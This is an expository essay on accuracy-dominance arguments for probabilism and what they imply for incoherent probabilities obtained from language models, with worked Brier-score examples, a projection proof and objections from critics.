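# Accuracy dominance and the incoherent probabilities of language models

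## Credences, coherence and how probabilities are obtained from language models

One set of probabilities accuracy-dominates another set for the same claims when it is closer to the truth however the world turns out. Philosophers use this relation to argue that degrees of confidence ought to obey the laws of probability, since by a theorem any set that breaks those laws is dominated by another set. The argument is now also applied to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When a researcher asks a model how likely a claim is to be true, and separately how likely it is to be false, the two probabilities often don't add up to 1. What the theorem implies for the model depends on what those numbers represent and how the researcher obtained them.

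### Propositions, worlds and probabilities

A proposition is something true or false, for example that it will rain in Bristol tomorrow or that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Two sentences with the same meaning express the same proposition. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone about to see a die roll who is more confident that it will land on six than that it will land on an even number. Each credence could be reasonable by itself, but the two conflict because six is an even number.

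Listing the worlds makes "fitting together" exact. A world here is an assignment of true or false to every proposition under consideration, and it need not settle anything else. Two unrelated propositions give four worlds, as *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (2013) sets out: both are true, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. Logically related propositions give fewer. For a die roll, "six" and "even" give three, because no roll is a six without being even, and a proposition and its negation give two.

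Now spread a total weight of 1 over the worlds, with no negative weights, and let the probability of a proposition be the combined weight of the worlds where it is true. The result is a probability function. For a finite stock of propositions, closed under "and", "or" and "not", the same functions are exactly those that take values between 0 and 1 and satisfy two axioms:

$$c(\bot)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad c(\top)=1$$

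$$c(A \lor B)=c(A)+c(B) \quad\text{whenever } A \text{ and } B \text{ cannot both be true}$$

Here $\bot$ is a proposition false in every world and $\top$ is one true in every world. The axioms imply, for instance, that "A and B" never gets a higher probability than A alone, and that logically equivalent propositions get the same probability. They are also hard to satisfy fully, because anyone who did so would be certain of every logical truth, however long and obscure.

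Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in A and 0.3 in not-A. A and not-A cannot both be true, so by the addition axiom the credence in "A or not-A" would have to be 1.2. But "A or not-A" is true in every world, so its probability must be 1. Therefore, no probability function assigns these two values. In terms of worlds, the A-world would need weight 0.9 and the other world 0.3, but the weights must sum to 1.

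A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability function could assign all of them, and incoherent otherwise. The definition applies even when a researcher has asked about only a few claims. Different probabilities for the same claims can each be coherent, such as 0.9 for A and 0.1 for not-A, or 0.2 for A and 0.8 for not-A.

### Scoring a set of probabilities

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A credence is then inaccurate to the extent that it lies far from the truth value of its proposition, and a scoring rule turns that distance into a penalty. The rule most common in this literature comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists had quarrelled for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), took up the problem at the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score of a set of credences $c$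 at a world $w$ is

$$B(c,w)=\sum_{X}\bigl(v_w(X)-c(X)\bigr)^2$$

where $X$ runs over the propositions and $v_w(X)$ is the truth value of $X$ at $w$. Lower is better. The incoherent pair from above gets these penalties:

| World | A at 0.9 | not-A at 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| A is false | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.30 |

The credences in A and not-A are the coordinates of a point in the unit square. The two possible worlds are opposite corners, (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if A is false, and the coherent pairs are the points on the diagonal between them. The pair (0.9, 0.3) is off that diagonal, and its Brier score at each world is its squared distance from that world's corner.

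Machine-learning papers usually average the penalties over many predictions instead of adding them up, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, does. For a fixed list of propositions, averaging changes the scale of the scores but not their ranking. Using a different scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score, can change the ranking as well.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

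Coherent probabilities can be less accurate than incoherent ones. A forecaster who gives A probability 1 and not-A probability 0 is coherent, but if A is false, the Brier score of that pair is 2, the worst possible. The incoherent pair of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for not-A would score 1.30 in the same case.

Calibration is a match between probabilities and frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the claims that get probability 0.7 are true, 20% of those that get 0.2, and so on. A credence can also be calibrated but inaccurate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone tosses a coin a thousand times and only the first toss lands heads. A credence of 0.001 in "heads on toss 1" matches the frequency of heads exactly, but the proposition is true, so a credence of 0.993 would have been much more accurate. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade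 and Zou (2026) make a related criticism of how researchers evaluate language models. If a model gets 60% of its answers right, a program that assigns 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The program is also calibrated only on that particular mix of questions, and the match disappears if we look only at the wrong answers.

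A calibrated forecaster can be incoherent most of the time. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to ten claims and their negations. For three of the claims, both the claim and its negation get 0.7. For another three, both get 0.3. For the remaining four, the claim gets 0.7, the negation gets 0.3, and the claim is true. Ten statements have then received 0.7, and seven of them are true (three from the first group and four from the last). Ten have received 0.3, and three of them are true. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated although six of the ten pairs are incoherent, because the pairs that sum to more than 1 and those that sum to less than 1 cancel out in the averages.

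Li, He and Li (2026) describe the opposite case in *Beyond Calibration*. When exactly one of three labels applies to an item, a system that assigns 1/3 to "the label is X" and 2/3 to "the label is not X", for every label and every item, passes all their tests of coherence but conveys nothing about the items. The averaged Brier score detects this lack of information. Lin and colleagues describe its standard decomposition into a term that is zero under perfect calibration, a term that rewards separating easy cases from hard ones, and a remainder that depends only on how often the claims are true. But a researcher can check coherence without knowing any of the answers, which matters for forecasts of events that haven't happened yet.

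### From next tokens to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In the textbook definition of *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), it is a collection of conditional probability distributions, one for each possible preceding text, over what comes next (including an end-of-text mark). Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe how a neural network produces such a distribution. It converts the text so far into arrays of numbers, passes them through many layers, and ends with a score $x_k$, called a logit, for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

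$$p_k=\frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The user or developer chooses the temperature $T$, which can change the probabilities considerably. With two candidate tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the token with the higher logit gets a probability of 0.98 at temperature 0.5, 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.73 at temperature 2.

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given "Who directed *Fight Club*?", the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities, perhaps "David". It adds "David" to the text, runs the network again, and draws "Fincher". Another run on the same question may produce different text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

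A researcher still needs a readout to get a probability that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and four readouts are in common use.

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. Given the prompt "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", the model might output "75%". This stated probability is ordinary generated text, so it can change from one run to the next, and it can be coarse. Li and colleagues collected 960 stated probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, and found only eight distinct values. Two of them, 0.95 and 0.05, made up 70% of the responses.

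A researcher can also use the model's token probabilities instead of its generated text. After "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or false?", the probability of the token "True" serves as the probability of the claim. Other tokens always receive some of the probability, so researchers usually divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". For multiple-choice questions, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) normalizes over the letters A to D in the same way. This method requires access to token probabilities, which vendors don't always provide. Participants in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quote an error message about token probabilities being unavailable for reasoning models, though one participant still got some from GPT-5.1. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest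 Gemini models*, a thread on Google's forum, the user J_Kvt reports that two recent Gemini models return no token probabilities, although an older one did.

Sampling does not require such access, but the researcher has to run the model many times. If the model answers "David Fincher" in 95 of 100 separate runs, the researcher puts its confidence at about 95%. If it answers Fincher 40 times, Quentin Tarantino 25 times and Sofia Coppola 35 times, the figure for Fincher is 40%. Longer answers rarely repeat word for word, so Matta and colleagues, who draw 16 answers to each question, have a language model sort them by meaning before counting. The frequencies depend on the temperature and on whether the developer has excluded unlikely tokens from sampling.

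The last readout is a probe, a small classifier separate from the language model. A researcher trains it to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it processes each statement. For a new statement, the probe also outputs a number between 0 and 1. Using a probe requires access to the model's weights. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews literature that finds probes appealing because activations can carry signals about truth that never appear in the text.

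The four readouts don't always agree, so the choice among them is more than a matter of convenience. Li and colleagues put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B under two readouts. For each of 160 items with three possible labels, they asked of every label whether it applied and whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of questions whose probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1. The sums differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 with token probabilities and 0.122 with stated probabilities. On average, token probabilities summed to less than 1 and stated probabilities to slightly more. In 196 pairs, the token probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" were both below one half. The study tested one mid-sized model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the sizes may not carry over to others. But the weights were identical in both conditions, so at least part of the incoherence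 comes from the readout. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides similar evidence from decoding experiments on a network's internals, in which token probabilities did not account for the confidence that the model stated.

### Why a valid distribution over tokens is not enough

The network's output is a probability distribution, so it obeys the axioms exactly for propositions of the form "the next token is *Paris*". This does not guarantee coherent probabilities for the propositions that strings express. Several strings can express one proposition, and the distribution divides its probability among them. Lin and colleagues note, for example, that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer.

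True continuations also compete with one another. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the word "airplane" in a small model, SmolLM2-135M. It was 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", where it makes the sentence true, and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an", where it makes the sentence false. The true completion is more probable, but 0.0055 does not measure how likely it is that a computer is not an airplane. The number is low because many other words would also complete the sentence truthfully. When Richardson and colleagues rescaled the figures to allow for the number of plausible alternatives, they got 0.58 and 0.001.

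Asher and Bhar (2024) prove this point in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*. In a probability distribution over strings, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to less than 1 if any third string has a probability above zero, whereas the probabilities of a proposition and its negation must sum to exactly 1. Every logical truth should also have probability 1, but a distribution over distinct strings can give probability 1 to only one of them. Asher and Bhar conclude that language models are bound to make logical errors. This conclusion also requires the premise that the probability of a string represents a degree of belief in what the string expresses. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the proof and take it as a reason not to treat string probabilities as credences.

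Asking yes-or-no questions and rescaling the answers avoids the competition between strings, but each question is still a separate prompt. Suppose that a model gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1 after "Is A true?", and "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.7 after "Is A false?" Each distribution is valid on its own, but together they contain the incoherent pair from the earlier example. The definition of a language model does not require the distributions after different texts to agree, so any agreement between them has to come from training. Testing coherence therefore requires comparing answers to different questions. Sampled frequencies of rival answers to a single question sum to 1 for any model, so checking their sum does not test coherence. Probabilities from probes can also be incoherent. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), probabilities from a probe met all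 four of the study's coherence conditions in at most 0.206% of cases for any model and subject area, though the tolerance was so fine ($10^{-8}$) that near misses counted as failures.

Current models are incoherent by less exacting standards. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against models' stated forecasts, and found substantial incoherence. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven of the most capable models and reports that persistent incoherence is a sign of factual error.

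Is the incoherence an error that someone could remove from a model's numbers without learning anything new about the world, and where does it come from? When sampled answers violate the axioms, Matta and colleagues allow that either the model's credences are incoherent or the sampling misrepresents them. Keeling and Street would add a more basic doubt, since they judge the evidence that language models have credences at all to be inconclusive.

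## The view that incoherence is guaranteed, removable inaccuracy

Anyone who knows how a set of claims is logically related can make incoherent probabilities for them more accurate without knowing which of the claims are true. For example, lowering the earlier probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.3 for not-A by 0.1 each gives 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to 1. The Brier score improves by 0.02 either way, from 0.10 to 0.08 if A is true and from 1.30 to 1.28 if A is false.

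According to the accuracy-first school in epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge and rational belief), incoherence is wrong because a person with incoherent credences accepts inaccuracy that she could remove by logic alone. The same reasoning applies to the numbers that language models produce. Andrews and Sarkar credit Paleka and colleagues (2025) with showing that incoherent model forecasts can be improved, on average across the events, whatever the outcome.

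### From a miser's game to a theory of accuracy

The mathematics began with a game imagined by the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, as Joyce (1998) recounts in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*. A miser receives a dollar for reporting a number for each proposition on a list. Once the truth is known, she pays back a penalty equal to the average squared error of her numbers. Suppose she reports 0.6 for X and 0.2 for not-X. She pays 10 cents if X is true and 50 cents if it is false. If she had reported 0.7 and 0.3, she would have paid 9 cents or 49 cents, saving a penny in either case. De Finetti proved that for every incoherent list, some other list has a lower penalty whatever the truth turns out to be.

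Joyce kept the geometry but gave a different reason to care about the penalty. He used the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get in ten at-bats is either right or wrong, and a guess of two is as wrong when the player gets three as when he gets ten. An estimate is better the closer it is to the actual number, and 3.27 can be a sensible estimate even though nobody can get 3.27 hits. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value. The penalty then measures inaccuracy, so a person who wants accurate opinions has a reason to keep it low even if no money changes hands.

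This requires a suitable measure of inaccuracy. Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony had tried to justify the probability axioms by appeal to calibration, but Joyce showed that better calibrated credences can be further from the truth. Suppose that two of four propositions are true. Someone who gives all four a credence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives the true ones 1 and the false ones 0.1 and 0 is slightly miscalibrated, although all her credences are closer to the truth. Joyce therefore imposed six conditions on measures of inaccuracy. One is that moving a single credence closer to the truth, with the others held fixed, always reduces inaccuracy. The Brier score meets all six. He argued that, on any measure that meets them, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is less inaccurate in every world.

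Roger Rosenkrantz had earlier reached a similar conclusion by assuming that rational people minimise their expected inaccuracy. Joyce objected that an expectation is an average weighted by probabilities, and an incoherent person has no settled weights to use. Suppose exactly one of X, Y and Z is true, and she gives each a credence of 1/3 but gives "Y or Z" 3/4. Her weights sum to 1 if she divides the possibilities into X, Y and Z, but to 13/12 if she divides them into X and "Y or Z". Comparing inaccuracy world by world avoids this problem because it uses no weights. A large part of the argument's appeal is that it applies to the incoherent person without assuming that she already reasons with probabilities.

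Joyce's 1998 theorem did not rule out that coherent credences also have rivals that are more accurate in every world. If they did, dominance would be no reason to prefer coherence. According to Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, de Finetti had proved that coherent credences have no such rivals under the Brier score. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved the same for a broad class of scoring rules in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*.

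### The theorem and a proof for the Brier score

Take any finite list of propositions and any list $p$ of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each. Score $p$ by adding up the penalties for the separate propositions, using a continuous, strictly proper rule such as the Brier score. (Under a strictly proper rule, someone who holds a given probability expects to score best by reporting exactly that number.) Predd and colleagues prove that:

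- if $p$ is incoherent, some coherent list scores better than $p$ in every world;
- if $p$ is coherent, every other list scores worse than $p$ in at least one world.

For the Brier score, the proof of the first half needs only school geometry. With $n$ propositions, the truth values at a world $w$ are the coordinates of a truth point $v_w$ in $n$-dimensional space, and the list $p$ is another point. As in the unit square, the Brier score is the squared distance between them, $\|v_w-p\|^2$.

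The coherent lists fill the region that the truth points span. If $\lambda_w$ is the weight that a probability function gives to world $w$, then in coordinates

$$p=\sum_w \lambda_w v_w$$

so every coherent list is a weighted average of truth points. Conversely, the weights in any such average define a probability function. Mathematicians call the set of all these averages the convex hull of the points. For A and not-A, the hull is the diagonal of the unit square. Three truth points that do not lie on one line have a triangle as their hull.

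An incoherent $p$ lies outside the hull. The hull is closed and bounded, so it contains a point nearest to $p$, which is the projection $p^*$. This point is unique, because if two points of the hull tied for nearest, the point halfway between them would also be in the hull and would be nearer to $p$ than either.

Now take any point $v$ in the hull and move from $p^*$ a fraction $t$ of the way towards it. The whole path lies in the hull, so no point on it can be nearer to $p$ than $p^*$ is. The squared distance from $p$ along the path is

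$$\|p-p^*\|^2-2t\,(p-p^*)\cdot(v-p^*)+t^2\|v-p^*\|^2$$

where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If that product were positive, the middle term would outweigh the last one for small enough $t$, and the distance would drop below its own minimum. The product is therefore zero or negative. In other words, the lines from $p^*$ to $p$ and from $p^*$ to $v$ meet at a right angle or a wider one (unless $v$ is $p^*$ itself).

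The truth points belong to the hull, so the same holds for each of them. Expanding the score of $p$ around the projection gives

$$\|v_w-p\|^2=\|v_w-p^*\|^2+\|p-p^*\|^2-2\,(p-p^*)\cdot(v_w-p^*)$$

The last term, including its minus sign, is never negative. Dropping it leaves

$$B(p,w)-B(p^*,w)\;\ge\;\|p-p^*\|^2$$

Hence the projection beats $p$ in every world, by at least the squared distance between the two.

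Predd and colleagues begin with two events, E and F, where E cannot happen unless F does. A forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is incoherent, and they point out that a forecast of 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F would be more accurate in every possible case. The closest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both, at a squared distance of 0.08 from the original.

| World | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
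|---|---|---|---|
| E and F both happen | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Only F happens | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

The projection gains exactly 0.08 in two of the worlds and 0.48 in the world where only F happens. The alternative that Predd and colleagues give gains 0.735 in that world but only 0.035 in the other two. Many coherent lists usually dominate an incoherent one, and which of them is best depends on what happens.

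### Why no replacement guarantees more

No replacement has a larger guaranteed gain than the projection. Let $q$ be any replacement for $p$, and let its gain at a world be $G_w(q)=\|v_w-p\|^2-\|v_w-q\|^2$. When we multiply this out, the squares of $v_w$ cancel, and what remains depends on $v_w$ only linearly. The projection is itself a weighted average of truth points, with some weights $\lambda_w$. Because of the linearity, averaging the gains with those weights gives the same result as putting $p^*$ in the place of $v_w$:

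$$\sum_w \lambda_w\,G_w(q)=\|p^*-p\|^2-\|p^*-q\|^2$$

The right-hand side is at most $\|p^*-p\|^2$, and equals it only when $q$ is the projection. Because the smallest of several numbers cannot exceed their average, any other replacement gains less than $\|p^*-p\|^2$ in at least one world.

The second half of the theorem follows from the same equation. If $p$ is coherent, it is its own projection, and the average gain from switching to $q$ is $-\|p-q\|^2$. This is negative whenever $q$ differs from $p$, so $q$ must be worse in some world.

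Predd and colleagues use the same argument for a class of other scoring rules, but measure distance with a Bregman divergence matched to each rule. The score of a list is its divergence from the truth point plus an amount that doesn't depend on the list. Projecting by that divergence again guarantees a gain at least as large as the divergence between the old list and the new one. They treat separately the cases where a rule such as the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later work that drops the assumption that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for single propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* sketches a proof without that assumption, in which the distance from a coherent set of credences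 to a rival set is the accuracy that someone with the coherent credences would expect to lose by switching.

### A forecast of a stock's return

Andrews and Sarkar asked language models about a stock's return on a future trading day, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. In one case they report, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two events exclude each other and together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167. They add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low.

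Taken by themselves, these three events allow three worlds: the first event occurs, the second occurs, or neither does. The truth points are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the hull is the triangle between them. The shortest way to the triangle is to spread the discrepancy equally, raising the first two numbers by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111. The projection is about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806. Here are the squared errors before and after the change:

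| World | First event | Second event | Union | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occurs | 0.3600 → 0.3468 | 0.1469 → 0.1556 | 0.0336 → 0.0378 | 0.5405 → 0.5401 |
| Second occurs | 0.1600 → 0.1690 | 0.3803 → 0.3667 | 0.0336 → 0.0378 | 0.5739 → 0.5735 |
| Neither occurs | 0.1600 → 0.1690 | 0.1469 → 0.1556 | 0.6670 → 0.6489 | 0.9739 → 0.9735 |

The total falls by about 0.0004 in each row. The exact decrease is the squared distance from the original point to the projection, which is three times the square of 0.0111. The decrease is the same in all three worlds because the line between those two points meets the triangle at a right angle, so Pythagoras's theorem applies to every corner.

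But in every row only one of the three errors falls, and the other two rise. If the first event occurs, for example, the correction has raised the probability of the second event from 0.383 to 0.394, away from the truth, and lowered the probability of the union, which is true. The improvement on the first event is just large enough to outweigh both of these increases in error. The guarantee therefore covers only the total error, not the error of each answer. It couldn't cover each answer, because 0.383 is a coherent probability for the second event on its own, and by the second half of the theorem no other probability dominates it.

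The gain is also tiny, less than a tenth of one percent of the total error in any row, although Andrews and Sarkar describe the case as particularly incoherent. It is this small because it depends on the square of the discrepancy, so a discrepancy half as large brings a quarter of the gain. For a claim and its negation, the guaranteed gain is half the square of the difference between 1 and the sum of their probabilities. In Li and colleagues' tests of Qwen3.8-27B, the average guaranteed gain is therefore at least 0.043 per pair for token probabilities and 0.007 for stated probabilities. Accuracy-first philosophers can accept that many such gains are small, because they claim that the loss is avoidable whatever its size.

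### From the theorem to a norm

Philosophers want to establish probabilism, the principle that a rational person's credences obey the probability axioms, but a theorem about distances does not establish it alone. *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism* (Kelley 2023) sets out the standard argument premise by premise, drawing on Richard Pettigrew's 2016 book as well as on Joyce.

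The argument's deepest premise is that accuracy is the only basic source of epistemic value in a credence. Pettigrew calls this veritism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). Joyce grants that we also want our opinions to be informative, simple and well justified, but he confines his measure to accuracy. The argument depends on this premise because a dominating set of credences might otherwise be worse in some other respect, such as how well it fits the evidence, and then its greater accuracy would not settle which set a person should have.

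Defenders of veritism try to show that the other virtues matter because of accuracy. Coherence is their easiest case, because the theorem offers an explanation of why incoherent credences are bad, which is that they are needlessly inaccurate. Their opponents may hold instead that incoherence is bad in itself. Using the theorem to support veritism looks circular, because the argument for coherence already assumes veritism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that both sides can accept a conditional: if accuracy is all that matters, then credences should be coherent. Defenders use only this conditional to show that veritism can account for the value of coherence.

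Fit with the evidence is harder to explain in this way, since coherent credences can still ignore the evidence entirely. The defence therefore relies on a further accuracy argument for each of several principles, including that people should update by conditional probability when they learn something new, and that their credences should follow the known objective chances. This work is still unfinished. Christopher Meacham has objected that the arguments use different rules of choice, which may be incompatible.

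The next premise restricts which measures of accuracy are legitimate. In Kelley's statement, a legitimate measure is continuous and strictly proper, and it adds up the penalties for individual propositions. Joyce argued for such restrictions in 1998 and changed his argument in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). There he argued that any coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some possible evidence, so an acceptable measure must never lead someone with those credences to expect other credences to be as accurate as their own. Pettigrew instead starts from the idea that accuracy is closeness to the credences of someone who knows everything.

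The last premise is a rule of choice. Joyce's argument needs only the simple rule that a rational person never takes an option when another is better in every world. Pettigrew found this too strong. Suppose someone may name any whole number and will receive that many pounds. A larger number would always have been better, so the simple rule makes every choice irrational. Pettigrew's replacement counts an option as irrational only if another option dominates it and nothing even weakly dominates that other option. (One option weakly dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better.) The argument therefore needs the second half of the theorem. Every incoherent set has a coherent rival that dominates it, and nothing dominates the rival, so the modified rule applies. Critics dispute the step from dominance to criticism even in this form. The step also presupposes that adopting a credence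 doesn't change which world is actual.

The older defense of probabilism is the Dutch book argument, in which a bettor with incoherent credences accepts bets that together lose money in every world. In the stock example, someone who trades at the model's numbers can buy a third of a unit on each of the first two events for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a unit on their union for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and she keeps 0.0111. De Finetti proved that such a sure profit exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent, so the Dutch book and accuracy arguments rule out the same sets of probabilities, but they differ on what is wrong with them. Joyce objects that losing money is a practical reason to change one's credences, while a philosopher of knowledge wants a reason that concerns their truth. Brian Skyrms reads the bets as a dramatic illustration of a deeper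 inconsistency, valuing the same prospect differently under different descriptions. Joyce accepts this reading but replies that the inconsistency is then one of preferences, and that it remains unclear what is wrong with the beliefs. The accuracy argument is meant to identify the fault in the beliefs without relying on a bettor.

### Infinitely many propositions

Any test of a language model uses a finite list of questions, so the finite theorem covers the numbers the test yields. Probabilism is supposed to apply to infinite sets of credences too. For example, a person can have, for every $n$, a credence of $(1/2)^n$ that a fair coin will land heads $n$ times in a row.

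Kelley extended the first half of the theorem to infinite lists that we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, for a family of measures that includes the Brier score. An incoherent set has a coherent rival that is at least as accurate in every world and more accurate in at least one. The rival is more accurate in every world if the original set's penalty is finite in every world.

The second half can fail. In one of Kelley's examples, the propositions are "the number is at least 0", "the number is at least 1" and so on, and the credences are 1, $1/\sqrt2$, $1/\sqrt3$ and so on. These credences are coherent, but whatever the number is, all but finitely many of the propositions are false, and the squared errors on the false ones ($1/n$ for every $n$ from some point on) have an infinite sum. Someone who is certain that the number is 7 has a finite penalty in every world (if the number is 10, for example,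 she is wrong about three propositions and her penalty is 3), so her dogmatic opinion dominates the cautious one. Sean Walsh restored both halves by giving successive propositions weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which keep the total finite. Kelley notes that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014), had also identified infinite cases in which coherence is enough to avoid dominance in every world.

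For still larger sets, the usual conditions on measures can conflict. Alexander Pruss proved that no strictly proper, real-valued measure exists when someone has a credence in every subset of an uncountable set of worlds. In a later paper, Kelley responds by scoring credences only within particular questions, where accuracy is well defined. He proposes that people should avoid credences that a rival would dominate on some such question, provided that they have alternatives that are not dominated on any. This extends probabilism to sets of any size, but it requires a new norm that was not needed in the finite case.

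### Which part of the argument needs a believer

The proof assumes only that $p$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. It would hold even for three randomly generated numbers, once each was assigned to one of the three events. It therefore holds for stated probabilities, token probabilities, sampled frequencies and probe outputs, whatever goes on inside the model. Andrews and Sarkar write that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs.

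Calling an incoherent agent irrational requires more than showing that incoherence guarantees removable inaccuracy. In Joyce's formulation, a rational agent must evaluate her partial beliefs by their accuracy and strive for a set that is likely to be as accurate as any alternative. A random number generator has no partial beliefs and does not strive for accuracy, so its incoherent output is no reason to call it irrational. Whether a language model is different depends on whether it has credences and whether the numbers collected from it express them. Andrews and Sarkar's baseline procedure put each question to the model in a separate session, without access to the other answers. Answers collected this way show an incoherent state of mind only if they all express a single set of credences.

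The user of a model certainly has beliefs. An investor who adopts 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 as her own credences is incoherent, and if the premises are right, she is irrational to keep them. If she only wants a low total Brier score on the three questions, she doesn't need the premises about rationality, because replacing the numbers with their projection guarantees a slightly lower total.

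## The view that the guarantee says little about where a model is wrong

Projecting a model's probabilities lowers their total Brier score in every world, but the calculation is the same regardless of which probability was wrong. Critics of the accuracy argument accept the theorem but doubt that it tells anyone which credences to adopt, or that it shows that a person with incoherent credences is irrational. They write about people, but several of their objections also apply to a language model's probabilities.

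### Coherence alone is not repair

Suppose again that a model gives 0.9 to A and 0.3 to not-A. A user who wants coherent numbers can give A any probability $x$, as long as not-A gets $1-x$. The penalty is then $2(1-x)^2$ if A is true and $2x^2$ if A is false. To beat the original in both worlds, the first must be below 0.10 and the second below 1.30, which requires

$$1-\sqrt{0.05}<x<\sqrt{0.65}$$

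or roughly 0.776 to 0.806. The other coherent pairs, about 97% of the diagonal, do worse than the original in one of the two worlds. They include both repairs that change only one answer:

| A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (original) | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 (projection) | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

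Someone who changes only one answer assumes that the other was right. If 90% of claims like A are true, answers of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average penalty of 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the projection and 0.22 for the original answers. If only 70% are true, the same change gives an average penalty of 0.50, which is worse than the original 0.46. A user who knows which answer to trust can therefore reduce the average penalty by twice as much as the projection does, but a user who guesses wrong would do better to keep the original answers. The projection avoids this risk by moving both answers equally, but it leaves nearly all of the large error in place if A is false.

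Defenders of the accuracy argument can answer that it is enough to show that incoherent credences have a serious defect that coherent ones lack, without specifying which credences should replace them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reply to Aaron Bronfman's objection that different measures of inaccuracy may favor different replacements. The reply may be enough for a theory of rationality, but it does not help a user decide which of a model's two answers is at fault.

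### When the evidence rules out every dominating set

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that a person's evidence can exclude every set of credences that dominates hers. Suppose she knows that a trick coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. Her credence in heads matches that chance, but her credence in tails is 0.7. Every coherent pair that dominates hers puts heads between about 0.248 and 0.255 (the projection puts it at 0.25), which contradicts what she knows about the coin.

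Incoherent alternatives don't help her either. If her credence in heads stays at 0.2, any change to her credence in tails moves it further from 1 or further from 0, which raises her penalty in one of the two worlds. Any dominating pair must therefore change the one credence she has good evidence for.

Easwaran and Fitelson suggest a weaker rule of choice. If someone's credences match her evidence, a dominating rival shows they are irrational only if the rival also matches the evidence. Under this rule, dominance gives no reason to criticise the pair 0.2 and 0.7 if that pair matches her evidence.

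Joyce replied in 2013 that he never meant to recommend the dominating credences. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, quotes his comparison with the weather: Churchill, in northern Manitoba, has better weather than Vostok in every season, but saying so does not recommend Churchill. According to Joyce, someone who knows the chance should think harder about her evidence and adopt 0.2 and 0.8. Here are the penalties for the coin:

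| Heads and tails | If heads | If tails | Average, given the known chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.7 (hers) | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.330 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 (projection) | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
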